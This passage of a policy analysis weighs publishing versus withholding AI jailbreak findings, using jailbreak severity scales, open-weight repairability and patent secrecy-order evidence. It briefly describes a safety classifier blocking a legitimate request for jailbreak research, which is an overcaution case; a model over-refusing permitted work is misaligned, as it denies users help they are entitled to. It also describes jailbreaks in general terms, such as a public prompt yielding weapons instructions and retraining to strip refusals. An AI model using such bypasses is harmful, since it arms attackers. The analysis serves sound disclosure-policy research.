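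The score measures only how much extra help the jailbreak provides, so attackers could do harm even with a score of zero. As MITRE's work shows, some systems may still contain the old flaw.

The moving baseline could also hide a growing danger. Suppose all eight developers in the running example release models that can help with the same attack once jailbroken. A jailbreak of any one model might score zero, because an attacker could use any of the other seven instead. Each developer could then truthfully report no capability gain, even though attackers had become more powerful overall. To know the total risk, a government would have to track the baseline as well as the individual scores.

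### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

CNAS proposed four axes a few days before Anthropic published the details of its scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later released a framework that resembles Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum scores each of its four measures from 0 to 3, is taking comments until 21 December, and advises against relying on the framework before then. The table matches the axes as closely as their definitions allow.

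| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra danger | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How attackers could get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Whether it works in long conversations and tasks | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |

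CNAS's diffusion axis is the most useful for deciding what to publish. At the low end, only one sophisticated team can produce the jailbreak. Higher up, less skilled groups share methods with one another. CNAS then distinguishes between openly publishing a technique and openly publishing the prompt itself. A researcher who describes a technique but leaves out the prompt still helps attackers, but less than one who publishes both.

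Any public technique gets the highest score on Anthropic's discoverability axis. The ease of weaponization score might reflect the difference between an outline and a ready-made prompt, but it assumes the attacker already has the "recipe". An assessor could therefore miss much of the benefit of withholding the prompt.

CNAS also wants the government to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and decide when disclosure is safe. Such testing would have helped with the Amazon report, because officials would have had their own comparison instead of relying on Anthropic's. But deciding when disclosure is safe would let the government delay publication, and officials might be slow to disclose a technique that intelligence agencies found useful.

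Resilient Cyber objects to leaving severity scales with the companies whose models they rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the same worry about bounties. Anthropic's scale gives special weight to capability gain, which was also the company's main argument in the Fable 5 dispute. That is a good reason for someone else to apply the criterion, though it doesn't make the criterion wrong. Resilient Cyber would prefer a scale run by OWASP, a software-security organisation, and Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's competing AI scoring project.

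The author also argues that severity is a poor guide to what attackers will do. Software companies have used a severity scale called CVSS for nearly 20 years. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. Security teams now also use a system that draws on data about real attacks to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Anthropic's draft includes no such estimate.

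The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that can change a company's computer systems than in a customer-service chatbot, so a researcher deciding whether to publish it would have to guess how thousands of customers had set up the model.

### Models that developers can and cannot repair

Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report because Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. When the company adds a classifier, it applies to every user, including attackers. Anthropic sends requests that the classifier blocks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

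Such a repair is less complete than a good software patch because it targets the reported behaviour, and a different prompt may still get through. Tighter classifiers also block more legitimate work, including the defensive work that publication is supposed to help. Resilient Cyber describes a case in which Fable 5 was asked to find research on jailbreaks and the classifier treated the request as suspicious.

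Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 that attackers already have. This is worse than the slow spread of the Log4Shell fix, because most owners of vulnerable software wanted to update it once they knew about the problem, while someone using an open-weight model to plan a crime has no reason to install a better safeguard.

Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that an open-weight model stays useful to attackers for 24 months and nobody can fix the copies. At £1m a month, publishing a jailbreak on the first day costs £24m. If nobody publishes and attackers have a 50% chance of finding it, the expected cost is at most £12m. Publication can help people choose another model or protect likely targets, but those benefits would have to be worth at least £12m to justify it.

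The result changes if attackers are almost certain to find another way past the safeguards, for example by retraining the model to remove its refusals. Publishing one more jailbreak would then add very little, because the £24m of harm would happen anyway. The most worrying publication is therefore one that defeats an open-weight safeguard that has otherwise held up well, which is also the result that anyone relying on the safeguard would most want to know.

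When nobody can repair the model, defenders can sometimes strengthen the targets it helps people attack. CNAS suggests that governments help strengthen computer systems that a jailbreak puts at risk. This could work for a flaw in a bank's software, but defending against advice on making a biological weapon would be much harder.

### What the evidence leaves out

There appears to be no public count of real attacks traced to published AI safety papers, though misuse does happen. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. But evidence that attackers used a model does not show whether they learned to misuse it by reading a paper, copying a prompt from a forum or working it out themselves.

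Evidence on how long published jailbreaks keep working is mixed. SC Media reports that an outside tester tried 30 public techniques on Fable 5 before its launch, and none got the model to comply with a single-message request related to planning cyberattacks, writing exploits or avoiding detection. Publication may have helped, since developers can learn from published attacks, but the test does not show why the techniques failed. But the AI Incident Database's *National security stakeholders* records that journalists repeatedly obtained instructions related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by using a jailbreak prompt that was already public. Publishing the prompt had not been enough to get the problem fixed, and OpenAI promised further protections after the journalists' findings.

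The time developers take to fix jailbreaks is also poorly documented. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier 22 days after its first release, which puts an upper limit on how long that fix took. But Anthropic was under exceptional pressure, and it spent some of those days negotiating with the government. Developers might take much longer to act on an ordinary report, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that outsiders often have no way to make one.

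Data on independent rediscovery would help most, because a jailbreak that several people have found is probably not much of a secret. CNAS's report that Amazon and several other companies got past Fable 5's safeguards within days suggests that expert teams can find weaknesses quickly, but it does not show whether they found the same weakness. In April 2026, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but its testers are unusually skilled, so their speed may not indicate how quickly ordinary criminals could find one.

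Events in early 2026 come close to testing whether publication helps attackers, but they do not show that it did. In January, Anthropic reported that over 1,700 hours of attacks on one of its defences had produced no universal jailbreak. In February, AISI published a more powerful attack method, and CNAS says that jailbreaks then became easier to find. However, AISI's later success, in an April test, was against a different company's system. AISI also invented the method, so its success does not show that anyone else learned from the paper. CNAS gives no example of a criminal using the method.

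Developers could fill some of these gaps with records they probably already have. Companies that run bounties can see how often two people independently report the same jailbreak, which would give a rough estimate of p. They could also compare how often people try a technique in the weeks before and after a paper describes it. The figures would have to separate successful attacks from failed ones and from researchers repeating the experiment, because a paper could increase attempts by attracting attention without helping anyone do harm.

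## What secrecy costs: evidence from patents kept secret

Keeping a result from attackers also keeps it from people who would have improved on it. This loss is hard to measure, because nobody can count the research that a secret result would have prompted if published. The closest evidence comes from American patent applications that the government kept secret for years and then released.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

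The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government keep an invention secret even if a private inventor developed it without public money. The patent office screens every application and shows the potentially sensitive ones to defence agencies. The office must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025).

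The order blocks publication and the patent, and it forbids the inventor to describe the invention to anyone who did not already know about it. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and faces up to two years in prison, the same penalty George Davida faced.

An order lasts for a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. Aftergood (2015), in *Patents Awarded to Formerly Secret Inventions*, gives the example of a laser tracking system whose patent application dated from April 1989. The patent office granted the patent in June 2015.

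Inventors can appeal a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for the harm it causes them and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. Losses are hard to prove because the inventor cannot show the invention to customers to find out what they would pay. In 1958 an appeals court ruled that inventors could sue while an order was still in force, with the trial held in private.

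*Invention Secrecy Activity*, the Federation of American Scientists' collection of patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 financial year. The patent office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020, and lifted 40. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the new orders. None of the 356 applied to a private inventor, though 25 of the previous year's orders did. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives an unofficial total of 6,543 for 2025.

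No order is publicly known to concern AI, but the public would probably not know if one did. The official figures do not break down the orders by technology, and FAS (2018) noted that the agencies had not released their current criteria. The last screening list to become public dates from 1971. It included solar power generators and computer-aided design, so officials have not always been interested only in weapons.

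FAS (2013) suggested that the orders on private inventors could also violate the constitutional right to free speech, but knew of nobody who had tested this in court.

### The wartime secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the government used an earlier version of this power much more heavily. The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications (Gross 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). Radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber were among the most affected subjects. The office lifted most of the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of that year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

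Gross found archive records of 8,475 orders, about three-quarters of the likely total. By 1979, 6,353 of the applications they covered had become patents. He left out the Manhattan Project because its patents were exempt from the mass release.

Gross measured follow-on invention by counting citations from later patents. A patent cites earlier patents on closely related inventions, so this count gives a rough idea of how much work followed in the same area. The secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. This doesn't show that secrecy encourages invention, because officials had picked inventions that mattered to the war.

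Gross instead used the sudden release in 1945. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 would come out within months. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with patents that officials had considered restricting but had left alone, adjusting for the field and the year of grant. Let S be the percentage of secret patents that at least one later patent cited, and N the same percentage for the comparison patents. The estimated benefit of shorter secrecy is then

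(S₁₉₄₅ − N₁₉₄₅) − (S₁₉₄₀ − N₁₉₄₀)

Among inventors without wartime government research contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited later than comparison patents, while those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. The 1945 patents were secret for less time, so shorter secrecy raised the chance of a later citation by 12.9 points, or about 15% of the average chance of 86%.

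Gross found a clear effect only in this group, not among government contractors or in the full sample. The difference may be because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers. Still, the result would be more convincing if it appeared in both groups.

The comparison also assumes that officials applied similar standards throughout the war. If they had become choosier, the later secret patents might have attracted more citations because they were better. Gross found little sign of this. How long a patent stayed secret made no difference to how often its inventors cited it in their later patents, which makes sense because they already knew what was in it.

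Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. The gap then faded, so secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on invention for a few years, not permanently. Shorter secrecy made a patent more likely to receive one or two citations but had no detectable effect on its chance of receiving many. Secrecy may therefore have affected the most valuable follow-on work less than the average suggests.

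Gross's method compares longer secrecy with shorter secrecy, so it cannot measure the full loss from keeping an invention secret instead of publishing it. It also misses most of what happened during the war, because American patents did not list citations until February 1947.

### Companies that changed direction

Secrecy orders also affected whether companies kept patenting in the same field after the war. Gross compared this outcome with the share of each patent owner's wartime applications in the field that the government had made secret. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in an owner's probability of patenting in a field if orders had covered all of its wartime applications there instead of none. The changes are relative to 1930–34.

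| Period | All owners | Owners without wartime research contracts | Owners with fewer than 20 pre-war patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | −27 | −40 | −67 |
| 1951–55 | −30 | −38 | −65 |
| 1956–60 | −25 | −26 | −40 |

An owner with secrecy orders on half its patent applications would have seen about half the change shown. Gross found no clear effect on contractors or on owners with more pre-war patents.

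These figures count only patents, so they miss any inventions that companies protected as trade secrets. Gross doubts that a switch to trade secrets explains most of the decline, because he would then expect large companies to have reacted more than small ones. He suggests that some companies gave up research, while others moved to new subjects and found it expensive to move back.

Wartime inventors could offer a secret invention to the government and ask for payment later. Gross (2019) notes in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, an earlier version of the study, that only a handful of claims are known and only a fraction of those succeeded. So the promise of compensation was probably little comfort to a small company that had lost its main product.

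Secrecy also delayed sales. Gross took 572 new technical terms from chemical patents and looked for them in five catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered restricting appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. This evidence comes from only one company, whose customers may have been able to buy substitutes elsewhere.

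It is unclear how much secrecy harmed American invention as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross therefore thinks the total effect may have been limited, but there is no good comparison group to test this.

### Whether the inventions stayed secret

The orders seem to have kept technical information out of public view. Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked their use in other patents and in millions of scanned books. Before 1945, terms from secret patents were no more common than terms from public ones. Use of the terms from secret patents jumped when the orders ended and stayed higher for at least ten years.

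Other wartime security measures must also have helped, so the secrecy orders were not solely responsible. The test also cannot detect spying. Soviet agents obtained many of the Manhattan Project's secrets without any new words appearing in American books as a result. Gross's findings may therefore be more encouraging for a government that wants to keep a result from ordinary criminals than for one worried about a foreign intelligence service.

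### Secrecy orders from 1982 to 2000

In a later study, *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) measure the harm from secrecy compared with publication. The main difficulty was that nobody can cite a secret patent, so they looked at the older patents on which the secret invention had built. If secrecy interrupts a line of research, those older patents should also receive fewer new citations.

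They started with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders, and dropped those with foreign owners. They then matched patents at two levels:

1. They matched each secret patent with public patents from the same field and filing year. The examiners of these public patents had all handled at least one secret application.
2. They listed the older patents that the secret and public patents cited. They matched these older patents by field, filing year and whether the owner was American. The matched patents also had to have the same number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order.

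The second level matters because it pairs older patents that looked equally promising until the secrecy order. The main analysis covers orders that lasted at least three years and compares 505 older patents cited by secret inventions with 1,244 cited by public inventions.

During the secrecy period, the first group received about 1.35 fewer citations per patent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues put the loss at 41%, based on the average of 3.31 citations across both groups. The loss is about 36% of the comparison patents' average of 3.72. A statistical method designed for counts gives an estimate of 29%.

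The gap kept growing after the government lifted the orders. Five years later it had reached 2.48 citations, or 45% of the average. Inventors did not make up the missing work in those five years, but the study does not show whether they did later.

Citations can be a poor measure of influence, so de Rassenfosse and colleagues also used software that compares the full text of patents to count later patents that closely resembled the older ones. Over the longer period, the group affected by secrecy had about 2.2 fewer similar patents, against an average of 8.1, a loss of about 28%. This is smaller than the loss in citations but still large.

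They also tested whether defence companies had kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. The loss was at least as large among companies without defence contracts, which makes this explanation less likely. The loss was clear only among inventors more than 500 kilometres from the older patent's owner. Nearby inventors may depend less on published descriptions because they can learn from colleagues and local contacts.

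The matching cannot rule out every difference between secret and public inventions. Officials may have known something about a technology's future that its citation record did not show. The study also counts only work in particular lines of research, so a 41% loss does not mean that society had 41% fewer inventions. Some researchers presumably switched to other work, which also had value.

### Paying inventors without publishing their work

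The secrecy orders blocked both publication and the reward that a patent would have brought. American law on atomic weapons also requires secrecy, but it lets inventors seek a reward. The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, bars patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons. The inventor must report such an invention to the government and can apply for an award. Information about the design of atomic weapons is automatically secret, whoever produces it.

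Officials deciding on an award consider how new, useful and important the invention is, what it cost to develop and how much of that cost the government paid. They do not have to grant an award. An inventor therefore faces a risk like that of entering a prize competition with no fixed prize or published rules for winning.

The best-known dispute over payment for atomic inventions concerned a method of slowing neutrons, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome had patented before the war. The US government used the method to make plutonium. In 1953, after years of argument, it agreed to pay $300,000, far less than the inventors' side had sought. The case shows how long it can take to agree on a price when the government is the only important customer. It does not show how well the awards for secret inventions work, because the patent was already public. How often inventors have received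 those awards is harder to establish.

In the running example, the government could give the finder an award of £1m, enough to cover its loss, and send the details of the safeguard only to vetted developers. But officials would have to judge what the safeguard was worth. This is harder than valuing a weapon, which only the government will use, because the safeguard's benefits are spread across eight companies and their customers.

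### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

Nobody can patent a newly found weakness or most basic theory, so many useful findings in AI safety never reach the patent office. The Invention Secrecy Act therefore gives the government little control over these findings, and patent citations would miss most of the research that builds on them. The two studies are stronger evidence that hiding a technical result reduces later work than they are for any particular figure for AI.

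De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply when inventors choose secrecy themselves. A company that does so decides which results to keep secret and can change its mind. A secrecy order also stops the inventor from sharing the result with a chosen partner without permission, whereas restricted release is designed to allow such sharing. Gross found no clear loss among wartime contractors, who could sometimes share what they knew, and this is mildly encouraging for vetted access. But the government was also their customer, which may have mattered more.

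The time scales also differ greatly. In the later study, secrecy orders lasting less than a year had no measurable effect, but orders that short usually delayed nothing. American patent applications at that time stayed confidential until the patent was granted, which typically took about two years. The result therefore doesn't show that a short embargo on an AI paper is harmless. AI researchers often post a paper within weeks of finishing it, so a six-month embargo is a real delay. If a defence against jailbreaks is useful for only 12 months, a six-month embargo deprives everyone outside it of half that time.

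Copying is also easier in AI. A company that read about a new radar in 1945 still needed a factory to build it, while an AI developer can sometimes try a new safeguard within days. Publication may therefore lead to follow-on work faster in AI than it did in the patent studies, and secrecy may prevent or delay more of it. But attackers can copy quickly too. When others rediscover a result independently, secrecy gives less protection but also holds back less follow-on work. The patent evidence cannot show which of these effects is largest.

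Both studies treat later inventions as a benefit. For dual-use research, some of the later work will be better attacks, and secrecy is meant to reduce that work. A 40% drop in follow-on research would be a serious loss for a new training method but might be welcome for a tool that generates jailbreaks.

Even so, the estimates can show how much follow-on research might matter to a decision about release. In the running example, sharing the safeguard with five vetted developers was better than open publication once the misuse cost, M, exceeded £3.5m. Suppose open publication would also prompt improvements worth £5m to society, and restricted release would lose 40% of that value, or £2m. Restricted release would then be better only if M exceeded £5.5m. The real loss might be smaller, because the five developers could still build on the safeguard and, as in Gross's study, the most important follow-on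 work might happen anyway.

Limits on publishing may also push some researchers into less restricted subjects. In Gross's study, small companies were the most likely to leave a field after secrecy orders, and many of the researchers who find flaws in AI models work alone or in small teams. If they cannot publish, they lose the papers that would help them get their next job or grant. A funder that limits publication may therefore have to pay them more to keep them working on dangerous flaws.
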